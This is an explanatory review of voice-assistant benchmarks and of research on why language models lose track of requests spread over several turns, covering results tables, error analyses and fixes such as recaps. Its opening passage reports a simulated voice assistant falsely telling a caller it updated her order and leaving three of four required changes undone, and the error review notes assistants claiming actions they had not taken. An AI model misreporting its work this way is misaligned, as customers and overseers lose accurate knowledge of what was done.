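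The assistant offers Mei a 500-piece jigsaw. She says yes, hears five seconds of silence, and moves on to her address. The assistant corrects the address in her profile, then falsely tells her it has also updated one of her orders. It never exchanges the jigsaw. Mei thanks it and ends the call. The assistant made one of the four database changes the task required.

Ray and colleagues describe their simulated caller as more patient than real users, so a real caller might have asked whether the exchange had gone through. The simulation's tools also respond instantly, so a real assistant would have more silences to fill.

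### Accents, noise and interruptions

Ray and colleagues added the parts of the realistic condition to the shop tasks one at a time to find out which part lowers performance. GPT-5 completed 81% of the same tasks in text, and GPT-4.1 completed 76%.

| Shop tasks | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
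| With interruptions and other turn-taking | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| With everything | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Accents lowered scores by an average of 10 points, more than any other single factor, but the effect differed greatly between companies. xAI's system lost 18 points and Google's lost one. A company that tested xAI's system only with American voices could therefore deploy it without noticing that it worked much worse for many of its customers.

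The small differences in the table deserve little weight. With 114 tasks, a score near 35% has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Chance may well explain why xAI's system did better with all the problems combined than with accents alone. The accents also came from a speech synthesiser, and the instructions for some voices changed more than the accent. For example, the Bengali caller was meant to sound far away and the French-speaking caller hurried. Ray and colleagues call the accent results indicative, not definitive.

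The turn-taking results show that a good speed score can mislead. OpenAI's system replied to every turn and stopped every time the caller interrupted, but it ignored only 6% of the sounds it should have ignored, such as coughs and asides. xAI's system ignored 57% of them, but it spoke before the caller had finished in 84% of turns.

### What went wrong in 91 failed calls

Two reviewers read 91 failed calls and labelled the first serious error in each. Some of the calls came from tasks that text models could do but most of the voice systems failed in clean audio. The rest came from tasks that most of the voice systems could do in clean audio but not in realistic audio.

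The simulated caller caused 14 of the failures, for example by hanging up too early. The assistant caused the other 77:

| Assistant's first serious error | Clean-audio failures | Realistic-audio failures |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning or a wrong action | 13 | 16 |
| Misheard speech | 10 | 16 |
| Made-up information | 6 | 6 |
| No response, or failure to detect speech | 1 | 4 |
| Ran out of time | 4 | 1 |

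Mishearing caused about a third of the assistants' first errors. It often happened early, while the assistant was trying to find the caller's account, and blocked everything that followed. Developers had told the assistants to ask callers to spell names and emails letter by letter, but the assistants still got letters wrong. The other two thirds of first errors would have happened even with perfect hearing. In some of those calls, the assistant forgot the second half of a request or claimed to have done something it hadn't.

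These proportions don't describe voice failures in general, because Ray and colleagues chose which tasks to review. The first group did not include tasks that text models also fail, where reasoning errors would probably be more common.

### How much of the loss comes from speech?

The gap between 85% and 38% reflects several changes at once. GPT-5 is a different model from any of the voice systems, and it could reason for as long as it needed before each reply. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first, scored only 54% in text. So 31 of the 47 points between GPT-5 and the best voice system in realistic audio already appear between two text models.

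On these averages, xAI's system in clean audio was only three points behind GPT-4.1 in text, because two large differences mostly offset each other. On telecoms tasks, xAI's system completed 58% and GPT-4.1 only 34%. On shop tasks, which depend heavily on names, emails and order numbers, xAI's system completed 48% and GPT-4.1 completed 76%.

A cleaner way to measure how much ability is lost is to give one model the same request as text and as speech. Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this at Dialpad, a business phone company, in *From Text to Voice*. They used speech synthesisers to read aloud 313 requests from Confetti, a text benchmark in which a model must choose the right software tool and fill in the right details. They also tested a cascaded version, in which the model read a transcript of the recording.

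| Model | Text | Speech | Transcript of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

These models scored between 1.8 and 4.8 points lower when the task was spoken. In τ-voice, GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 36 points below GPT-5 with clean audio, but here it scored less than five points below its own result on the written task. Neither way of handling speech was consistently better, since using a transcript helped Gemini slightly and hurt the other two models.

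Laskar and colleagues then looked at requests that a model handled correctly in text but not in speech. For Gemini and GPT-Realtime-1.5, more than half of these failures involved the right tool with a wrong detail, such as a misheard name. But in a quarter to more than a third of the failures, depending on the model, speech changed whether the model used a tool at all, and a better speech recogniser might not fix those failures.

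Confetti grades a single step, though, whereas a τ-voice call can need many. If a task has $k$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability

$$P = p^k$$

Suppose a model gets 98% of steps right in text and 94% in speech. If the steps were independent, it would complete a ten-step task 82% of the time in text and 54% in speech, so a gap of four points per step would become a gap of 28 points per task. Real steps aren't independent. An assistant can recover from an error by asking again, but a misheard email address can ruin every step after it.

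The measured loss also depends on how answers are scored. Confetti compares names and other text by similarity of meaning, while τ-voice requires the final database to match the correct one. An address with one wrong digit may therefore score almost as well as the right address on Confetti, but it fails on τ-voice. Word error rate, the usual measure for speech recognisers, has a related weakness because it weights every word equally. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes two recognisers that both got about 10% of words wrong on the same recordings, although one preserved 87% of exact values such as phone numbers and file paths and the other 79%.

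The wording of a request can matter more than whether somebody types or speaks it. When Laskar and colleagues rewrote the Confetti requests to be vague, Qwen3-Omni's text score fell by 24.6 points, almost 14 times its loss from speech. Clean recordings of well-formed requests therefore leave out much of what makes phone calls difficult. The synthetic voices may also be easier to understand than real callers, and Laskar and colleagues regard their test as an optimistic first check.

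Models lose much more ability when the task requires long reasoning. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (VERA), a 2025 benchmark, turned questions from text benchmarks into speech. On competition mathematics, a leading text model got 74.8% right and its voice counterpart got 6.1%. As in τ-voice, the text model had time to think and the voice model had to answer quickly, so this is mostly evidence about the effect of time pressure.

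Newer versions of Full-Duplex-Bench also test more than timing. In version 2, an automated examiner leads a voice model through a conversation of several turns, with tasks such as handling a correction or keeping track of a name. Ray and colleagues point out that these scenarios are scripted and have no real tools or database behind them. Version 3 uses recordings of real people, with hesitations and self-corrections, and requires the model to use several tools in a row. GPT-Realtime did best, completing 60% of the tasks. A cascaded system never missed its turn but took about ten seconds to respond. All the systems had trouble when speakers corrected themselves, which synthetic callers may do too rarely or too neatly. Both versions compare voice systems with each other, so they are less useful for measuring how much ability a model loses when it moves from text to speech.

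### From 38% to 67%, and later results

According to Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, the best score on τ-voice rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, when xAI released Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0. The 67% is almost certainly a score in realistic audio, because it was 29 points above the previous best, and the best earlier score in realistic audio was 38%. Doolpa's *xAI Launches grok-voice-think-fast-1.0* (2026) also describes the test as having background noise, accents and interruptions. This makes the result more impressive, since no earlier system had passed 51% even in clean audio.

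Sierra attributes the jump to reasoning, which Think Fast generates as part of the audio model. This fits the review of failed calls, where faulty reasoning was the most common error. But xAI may have changed other things between the two models, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Tests that vary the amount of reasoning within one model provide better evidence. GPT-Realtime-2 scored 71.8% on Big Bench Audio at its minimal reasoning setting and 96.6% at its high setting, while its delay rose from 1.12 to 2.33 seconds, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. Gemini also improved on that test with more thinking. However, the test consists of logic puzzles, and a customer-service call also requires the model to remember the policy and get the caller's name right.

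The same article also gives Think Fast a score of 52.1%, rather than 67%, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran τ-voice itself. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes the same number of tasks in each area and the same model playing the caller, with scores averaged over up to three trials. The 15-point difference is slightly larger than the drop from clean to realistic audio for any system in the original paper. Both scores are far above the earlier 38%, but they differ enough to leave a lot of doubt about how close voice has come to text.

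In October 2026, GPT-Live-1 scored 74.5% and Grok Voice 3.0, from SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), scored 71.6%, according to *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google* (Riley, 2026). These scores probably come from τ-voice 2.0, because Artificial Analysis describes its set-up for GPT-Live-1 under that version. Version 2.0 has 50 tasks in each area, a newer model as the caller and only two caller voices. It also discards and repeats calls in which the caller contradicts its instructions. Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions aren't comparable, so the change from 67% to 74.5% can't be read as a gain of 7.5 points.

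GPT-Live-1's score is also a weaker measure of what a voice model can do by itself, because the model ran with GPT-6 Astra in the background and Artificial Analysis gave it extra instructions to pass reasoning and tool use to Astra. This setup avoids much of the loss from reasoning quickly, but the background model still depends on what the voice model picked up from the speech and passed on.

Scores are higher still with human callers. Artificial Analysis asks people to complete the same scenario, such as booking a dental check-up or ordering two pizzas and a side for under $45, with two unidentified voice systems. It then checks whether each system took the correct final action. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026) lists success rates of 94.8% for Grok Voice 3.0, 89.1% for Gemini 3.8 Live and 87.4% for GPT-Live-1. Only 15 scenarios involve tools, and they look much simpler than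 most τ-voice tasks. The score also excludes calls where the participant strayed from the assignment. GPT-Live-1 beat Grok on τ-voice but lost to it here, so a company choosing between them would need to test both on calls like its own.

An even stricter test from Artificial Analysis covers the problem in the invented call. The model phones a customer to collect one missing detail, such as a name or an email address, and passes only if it records the detail correctly in normal audio, in heavy line noise and with heavy speech effects. A model that succeeded 90% of the time in each condition, independently, would pass all three about 73% of the time. A company whose callers have good connections might reasonably care more about the success rate in normal audio.

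### Voice assistants in daily use

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, uses Grok Voice for customer calls. Riley reports that it answers about 20,000 calls a day and, according to SpaceXSI, resolves roughly 70% of them without human help.

This figure doesn't measure how many customers got the right result. Mei Patel's call also ended politely, with no human involved and three of four changes missing, and a company that counts only transfers to staff would record it as a success. Doolpa reported the same 70% for the Starlink service in April. The figure may have stayed the same because many of the remaining calls require a person however capable the model is, or because the company rounds its numbers. It doesn't reflect the large gains on benchmarks since then.

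Alexa, Amazon's home voice assistant, was harder to rebuild because customers already relied on the old version. The original Alexa matched requests to a fixed set of commands. It couldn't hold much of a conversation, but it set timers and switched on lights quickly and predictably. Alexa+, which Amazon announced in February 2025, uses language models from Amazon and Anthropic and chooses between them depending on the request. A language model can phrase the same instruction in many ways, but the software that controls a lamp needs an exact command every time.

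Daniel Rausch, the Amazon executive in charge of Alexa, told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose in 2025 that early versions also took far too long to do something as simple as playing a song. They talked too much as well. To fix this, Amazon combined many models and sent each request to a suitable one. Roose liked how naturally he could talk to the finished product, but it did not respond when he asked it to cancel an alarm, which the old Alexa had done without trouble.

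Amazon has since said that customers have two to three times as many conversations with Alexa+ as they had with the old version. Many of these are probably new uses, such as planning a meal, that the old Alexa couldn't handle. But the count would also rise if people had to repeat requests that used to work the first time, and some owners have complained about slow or wordy replies to simple commands. To separate new uses from repeated requests, Amazon would have to publish how often Alexa+ completes the old commands on the first try, and how long it takes.

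## Why do models do worse when a request is spread over several turns?

Some of the τ-voice calls failed because the assistant lost track of part of a request, and typed chats have the same problem. Philippe Laban of Microsoft Research and three colleagues measured it in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), which appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They took tasks that models usually did well when the whole request came in one message, then gave the same models the same information a piece at a time.

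### One request in five messages

One task is a school maths problem about a boy called Jay. He makes 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. Laban and colleagues split this into five pieces, which they call shards:

| Message | What the user reveals |
|---|---|
| 1 | They want to know when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight |
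| 2 | His opponent is his sister |
| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs an hour |
| 4 | He needs 60 |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes |

If a model answers after the fourth message, its answer will probably be three hours. The fifth message makes that answer wrong, and the model then has to correct it.

A language model drafted each split by marking the separate facts in the original request and rewording them as things a person might type, with the overall goal first. To check that no information was lost, the researchers ran the original request, the pieces as a single list, and the same list in shuffled order, ten times each. They dropped the request if either list scored below 80% of the original. Two researchers then read every remaining split and corrected it by hand. This left 90 to 120 requests for each of six tasks.

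For most tasks, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has the full list of pieces and reveals at most one per turn, choosing the one that best fits the conversation. If the model being tested asks whether any snowballs melt, the user can supply that piece next. GPT-4o-mini also labels each reply, for example as a clarifying question or an attempt at an answer, and extracts any answer. The conversation ends when an answer is right or no pieces remain, and the model is scored on its best attempt. A model therefore gets up to five tries at Jay's problem when it comes in pieces but only one when it comes whole.

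The experiment had three main conditions. In the full condition, the model received the original request. In the concatenated condition, it received all the pieces as a bulleted list in one message. In the sharded condition, it received them one at a time. If rewording had made the requests harder, scores would have dropped in the concatenated condition.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and ran each request ten times per condition. These are the average scores across models, out of 100:

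| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Commands for software tools | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| School maths | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Table captions | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries with citations | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Models kept 95.1% of their full score when the pieces of a request came in one list, so rewording explains little of the loss. Very long text can't explain it either, because most of these conversations fit within 8,000 tokens.

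The paper's introduction reports a fall from 90% to 65%, which is a proportional drop of 28%, but its abstract reports a drop of 39%. The 39% is the better figure to use because it agrees with the detailed scores. It is an average of the proportional drops for each model and task.

### Aptitude and unreliability

An average can fall because a model can no longer do a task, or because it now succeeds only some of the time. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues calculated three numbers from the scores $S_1, \dots, S_N$ that a model got on repeated runs of one request:

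$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad A = \text{90th percentile of } S, \qquad U = A - \text{10th percentile of } S$$

$P$ is average performance, $A$ is aptitude (the model's score on a good run), and $U$ is unreliability (the difference between its scores on a good run and a bad one).

Suppose ten runs score 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 90 and 90. The average is 61. Aptitude is the 90th percentile, which is 90, and unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, which is 90 − 20 = 70. A model that scored 61 every time would have the same average, but its aptitude would be 61 and its unreliability zero.

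When requests came in pieces, aptitude fell by about 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's aptitude went from 83 to 71 and its unreliability from 13 to 50. Stronger models were more consistent when the whole request came in one message, but all the models were about equally inconsistent when it came in pieces, with roughly 50 points between a good and a bad run of the same request.

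The small fall in aptitude is weak evidence that models still do well over several turns, because high aptitude on four of the six tasks only means that the model sometimes succeeds. Answers on these tasks are either right or wrong, so every run scores 0 or 100. If a model gets a request right in anywhere from two to eight of ten runs, its aptitude and unreliability are both 100.

Splitting a request over just two messages is enough to cause the problem. Laban and colleagues took 31 requests with eight pieces each and merged the pieces into fewer, longer messages. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with everything in one message, 49 with two messages and 71 with eight. They conclude that the number of messages a request is split into matters little. GPT-4o did become less reliable with more messages, but the largest increase in unreliability came from the first split.

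### Four possible causes

In one transcript, a user asks Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, for the total calories in Andrew's pastries without saying what he baked. The model makes up four kinds, including a chocolate croissant and a hazelnut tiramisu strip, and estimates the calories in each. The user then says that Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, and later gives the facts needed to calculate their calories. The model also recalculates the calories in the pastries it made up. It correctly gets 40,000 calories for the rolls in one reply and 45,000 for the muffins in the next, but never adds the two totals.

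Laban and colleagues looked for patterns across their transcripts and proposed four causes. One is that models answer too early. In maths and Python conversations, the average score was 30.9 when the model made its first attempt in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it made it in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since a model may wait on some problems and not on others. On the other four tasks, models nearly always attempted an answer in their first reply, so the researchers couldn't make the comparison.

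Models also seem to rely too much on their own earlier wrong answers. Their attempts got longer as the conversation went on, as if they were adding to an old draft instead of starting again. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from a single message.

Facts from the middle of a conversation may get less attention. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents at each turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from the latest message and 13% to those from the first, but 8% each to those from the second and third.

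The last proposed cause is long replies. On five of the six tasks, conversations with the shortest replies scored 10 to 50% higher than those with the longest. The exception was commands for software tools, where conversations with the shortest replies scored lowest. Longer replies may contain more guesses, which the model can later confuse with what the user said. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the other models, possibly because reasoning models' replies were 33% longer on average.

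### What happens without the model's earlier replies?

Early guesses, old drafts and long replies can do harm later only because they stay in the context. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They ran the same kind of conversations with five models, then replaced every reply except the last in the transcripts with "Acknowledged". They left the user's messages unchanged and had the model write its final answer again.

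Removing the model's own replies raised the average score only from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Spreading the request over several turns had lowered the five models' scores by 0.137 to 0.224, or about 0.19 on average. Removing the replies therefore recovered roughly a seventh of the loss, which suggests that they did not cause most of it.

That small average combines large effects in both directions. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the edit turned 50.9% of the failures into successes and 14.7% of the successes into failures. Scores rose by 0.223 for tool commands and fell by 0.133 for Python functions, perhaps because a draft program contains useful work, while an early tool command is mostly a guess. The effect also depended on the model. DeepSeek V3.2 did clearly worse without its replies, and the other four models did better.

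Some of those failures might have become successes on any second try. Li and colleagues checked this with 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations. When the model wrote its final answer again, it scored 0.358 higher with the earlier replies removed than with the history unchanged. The researchers had selected these conversations, and many had gone badly, so the size of the gain won't apply to conversations in general.

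The length of old replies apparently makes no difference to the score, so any harm they do must come from their content. In 264 conversations, replacing old replies with a single word raised the score by 0.069, and replacing them with repeated filler of the same length as the originals raised it by 0.068.

The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had scored worse than the single-message version. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. But 57.6% of replacements didn't change the result, and 10.8% made it worse. Earlier replies were only slightly more likely to be harmful than later ones, which weakly supports the idea that premature answers cause most of the harm. A product therefore can't fix the problem by deleting replies by age.

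*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion from real chats. Models often replied about as well with a shortened history as with the full one, and removing their old replies partly restored performance on maths problems spread over several turns. But a product that always deleted old replies would fail on a message like "10 more", which refers back to one.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues instead that models can still do the task but misread what the user wants. In its experiments, a second model rewrote the user's messages as clear instructions before the assistant saw them, which substantially reduced the drop in performance. The small fall in aptitude fits this account. But if misreading were the whole problem, telling the model exactly what the user wants should eliminate the drop.

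### When the user changes the request

The simulated users in the original experiment only add facts. Real users also correct themselves and move on to related tasks. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built conversations that include all three behaviors in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*. A user might ask for a restaurant in New York, add that they are vegan, change the location to Brooklyn, and then ask the assistant to book a table.

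The researchers built each conversation backwards. They took a task from an existing benchmark as the user's final request and had GPT-5.1 invent facts that the user could later correct and earlier tasks that could lead up to it. The benchmark's own program could then mark the final answer. In the main test, the user added facts twice, revised facts twice and switched tasks twice, over seven messages. The table compares each model's score on the single request with its score at the end of the conversation:

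| Model | School maths | Database queries | Web research | Software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5% | 80 → 71% | 65 → 57% | 86 → 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0% | 75 → 72% | 51 → 40% | 86 → 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5% | 76 → 53% | 36 → 15% | 76 → 76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0% | 72 → 66% | 49 → 34% | 72 → 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5% | 75 → 67% | 50 → 33% | 84 → 0% |
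| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5% | 61 → 56% | 17 → 5% | 56 → 0% |

GPT-5.5 made almost no errors on school maths when each problem came in one message, but it failed nearly one problem in five when the problem was spread over several turns. Its drop of six percentage points on software tasks is much less certain, because there were only 50 tasks and the drop amounts to three of them.

The zeros on software tasks come largely from the test's limit on tool calls. To fix a bug, a model has to call tools that search files, edit code and run tests, and most models were allowed at most 100 calls per message. Tack and colleagues report that several models, including GPT-5.1, reached this limit. They also found that fewer than 4% of calls on the software tasks edited or ran code, while the rest looked through files. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 reached the limit even more readily, so the researchers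 raised theirs to 200 calls. DeepSeek then scored the same in both conditions. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 might also have scored well above zero with a higher limit. Running out of calls is still a failure for a product with a similar limit, but it doesn't mean that these models can't follow a changing request.

On school maths, task switches did the most harm. GPT-5.5 scored 96.0% when the user only added facts, 97.0% when the user only revised them and 87.5% when the user only switched tasks. On web research, its score fell from 65% to 46% when the user added facts gradually, but only to 62% when the user switched tasks. A model that starts searching with half the facts may fill its context with irrelevant results.

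Tack and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 to describe the user's current request after each message in the maths conversations. Its description was right 98% of the time when the user had added facts twice, but only 82% of the time after two task switches, so misreading the request is part of the problem.

Having to piece the request together from several turns explains only part of the drop. In another test, restating the user's full current request at every turn raised GPT-5.5's score on database queries with task switches from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached on the single request. With 100 queries, the remaining five points could be chance. But *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with different conversations. Average scores fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as conversations contained more facts that the user had replaced or withdrawn.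 Giving the model the correct final request helped but did not restore its single-turn performance. Outdated information apparently lowers performance even when the model has a correct statement of what the user wants.

### Patients' follow-up questions and document search

Answers can also get worse during a conversation because the questions get harder. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) collected conversations between patients and verified medical professionals on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. It gave models the patients' questions in order and used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the professional's. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on first questions and 59.0 on third ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell further, from 72.3 to 47.3.

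Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' previous answers with the professionals' to test whether the models' earlier mistakes caused the decline. GPT-5's score on third questions dropped to 50.0, and only Claude Haiku improved significantly, by 3.6 points. Munnangi and Savage conclude that most of the decline comes from harder follow-up questions. The professionals' answers may also have given GPT-5 less to build on, because they averaged 62 words, compared with 386 for its own.

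Munnangi and Savage also found that GPT-5 gave a wrong answer 38.6% of the time after a wrong one, but 6.3% after a correct one. They describe this as errors spreading through the conversation, but a difficult medical case could produce the same pattern because every question about it would be hard. The original experiment avoids this by giving models the same task both whole and in pieces.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, used such a comparison for assistants that search a collection of documents before they answer. One of their questions asks who married a man who starred in *Marcus Welby, M.D.* In the split version, the user first says they want to know who married someone and names the show only in the third message, so an assistant that searches after the first message has almost nothing to search for.

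Answer quality fell by an average of 11.7% across ten models and seven search methods when the software searched with everything the user had written so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message. When it used all the messages, unreliability rose by 47% and aptitude fell by only 1.9 points, much as in the original experiment.

Unlike in that experiment, rewording hurt some systems a lot. A keyword search method lost 11.7 points when the question became a list of clues in one message, because the new wording matched different documents. It regained 5.2 points when the clues came one at a time and it could search repeatedly. Methods that first used a language model to extract names or keywords from the question lost at most 2.8 points from rewording. Even when searches found every passage needed for both the single question and the conversation, answers in the conversation scored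 11.6 points lower, because the models failed to put the evidence together.

### Artificial users and older models

One objection to the original experiment is that nobody talks like its simulated users, who reveal one small fact at a time. Laban and colleagues agree that the experiment is a stress test and doesn't measure ordinary conversation. They argue that real conversations are probably harder for models, because the simulated users state a clear goal at the start, supply every necessary fact by the end and never give up in frustration. But simulated users rarely tell the model that it is wrong, whereas a person who saw invented pastries in a calorie count would probably object. The comparisons with real people showed that simulations can make assistants look better or worse than they are.

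The 39% loss also applies only to certain kinds of task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a ten-sentence German document just as well two sentences at a time as all at once. A new sentence rarely changes the translation of the previous one, whereas a new fact about melting snowballs changes the whole answer to the snowball problem. Laban and colleagues expect large losses when the output must meet several requirements and each new one affects the entire result. Many real chats aren't like this. In the conversations studied in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, users' follow-up messages often contained enough information for the model to answer without the earlier messages. The average loss across all chats is therefore probably well below 39%.

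Newer models still do much worse when a request is spread over several turns, though they lose somewhat less than the older models tested originally. In the same kind of test by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete requests but lost more than GPT-5.6 Luna.

Models may be improving faster on simple cases. In the original experiment, GPT-4.1's score on school maths fell from 91.7 to 70.7 when the facts came gradually. In the later test, GPT-5.5's score fell only from 99.0 to 96.0 when the user added facts in two steps. The later test used fewer messages and a different script, which may explain part of the difference.

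### Fixes that need no training

Laban and colleagues tried two ways of reminding models what the user had said. In one, every new message repeated all the earlier facts. In the other, the conversation ran as usual, and then a final message told the model that its previous answers were wrong and listed all the facts again. These are the average scores on the four tasks with right and wrong answers:

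| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Facts in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Facts spread over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Earlier facts repeated at every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Recap at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating the facts at every turn recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. A recap in the last message recovered about half for both models, but it is harder to use in a product because no one can know in advance which message will be the last.

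GPT-4o scored 76.6 with the recap and 90.9 with the single list, although both contain the same facts. The main difference is the conversation before the recap, which still lowered the model's score by about 14 points after it had all the facts in one place. Li and colleagues found that removing the model's old replies without collecting the facts also recovered little on average. A fresh chat that starts with the complete list removes the old replies and puts the facts together.

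Laban and colleagues likewise advise users to ask the model to gather everything they have told it when a conversation has gone wrong, and then paste the result into a new chat. Some users of the coding tool Cursor already start new chats as often as they can. This works, but the user first has to realise that something is wrong.

For the document-search assistants, recaps recovered 92 to 123% of the loss with the three search methods that extract names or keywords first, and only 7 to 39% with the other four. A recovery of 100% means the assistants did as well as with a single question. Handa and Azad explain that a recap keeps the conversational wording, which those four methods handle badly.

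Lower temperature seems an obvious remedy for unreliability. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. If the model gives token $x$ a probability of $p(x)$, then at temperature $T$ it picks that token with probability proportional to

$$p(x)^{1/T}$$

At temperature $T = 1$, the model samples from its original probabilities. As $T$ approaches zero, it almost always picks the most likely token. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when the whole request was in one message, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 when the request was spread over several turns. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability didn't fall at all in the multi-turn case. Both models' unreliability was still about 30 when the simulated user's temperature was also set to 0. In practice, models can give slightly different outputs even at zero temperature, and one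 different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

A warning in the system prompt helped even less. When Laban and colleagues told GPT-4o that the user might not provide everything at once and that it could ask for clarification, its average score rose from 59.1 to 60.2, with a gain of seven points on one task and a loss of six on another. A similar instruction had mixed results in the medical tests described earlier. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) instead trains the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers and for holding back when it can't yet answer.

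## Can tuning make a model reliable across turns?

Tuning a model on conversations might stop it from losing track of a request, a problem that recaps and fresh chats only work around. Developers of open models have done little of this tuning, according to *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026). The published training recipes for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 consist mostly of single-turn examples, and their developers added some longer conversations without systematically working out what these contributed. Most of the researchers behind *TURNWISE* work at the Allen Institute for AI, which made both models.

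### Why the usual training favours a guess

Single-turn examples are easy to make because each needs only one request and one good reply, and developers can reuse the request for every later model. Stored conversations are harder to reuse because the user's second message was a response to whatever the original model wrote. If a new model writes something else, the conversation needs a new second message. Developers can pay people to write these messages throughout training or use simulated users, which often behave unlike people.

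Scoring each reply separately can also favor guessing over asking. Suppose a user asks for a weekend plan and doesn't mention a budget. The model can guess the budget and write a full plan, or it can ask. A grader who sees only the model's next reply might give the plan 7 out of 10 because it looks complete, and the question 4 because it contains no plan.

Now suppose the grader waits until the end, scores the final plan, and takes off one point for each extra exchange. A plan with the right budget scores 9. The model guesses correctly 40% of the time. When it guesses wrongly, the user corrects it and the model patches its old draft, which ends up at 6, or 5 after the deduction. On average, guessing earns

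$$0.4 \times 9 + 0.6 \times 5 = 6.6$$

and asking earns $9 - 1 = 8$.

| First reply | Score for that reply | Average score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A full plan based on a guess | 7 | 6.6 |
| A question about the budget | 4 | 8 |

Training on the first column teaches the model to guess, and training on the second teaches it to ask. Even under the second column, though, a model that can usually tell what the user wants should answer without asking. If it guesses correctly with probability $p$, guessing earns $5 + 4p$, which is more than the 8 for asking once $p$ is above 0.75.

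M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, express the same idea as the value of a question $q$:

$$V(q) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)]$$

Here $o$ is the user's answer, $y$ is the model's output, and $U(y)$ is its value to the user. The formula subtracts the highest expected value without asking from the highest expected value after hearing the answer. In the example, the question adds $9 - 6.6 = 2.4$ points and carries a one-point penalty.

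### TurnWise: the same request with and without a conversation

Graf and colleagues built a test that separates a model's trouble with conversation from its trouble with the task. They took requests from AlpacaEval, a single-turn chat benchmark, and added related requests and replies before each one to make conversations of up to eight user messages. In one conversation, the user first asks about memorable game-winning plays in sports history, then asks the model to describe a championship's final seconds as a commentator would. The model answers the last request twice, once at the end of the conversation and once as a single prompt, and GPT-4.1 picks the better reply.

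If the conversation makes no difference, the reply written in conversation should win 50% of the time. It won 40.2% of the time for GPT-5 Chat, 47.6% for GPT-5.2 and 34.0% for the open model Olmo 3.1 32B. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, scored 53.2%, so decline isn't inevitable. An older GPT-4 model wrote all the earlier replies, so the declines weren't caused by the tested models' own early mistakes.

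The test is mild because every request makes sense by itself, so a model could answer it without using the earlier messages. A model could score 50% on this test and still fail the snowball problem, where it has to combine facts from five messages.

The researchers built the training data from real first messages in WildChat. For each one, GPT-4.1 wrote one to seven other messages, either paraphrases, like those a dissatisfied user might send, or related questions. The researchers put these before the original message and had a strong model write the replies. This method avoids the work of simulating a user's reaction to each reply, but as a result no user message responds to anything the assistant wrote, so the data contains no follow-ups like "10 more".

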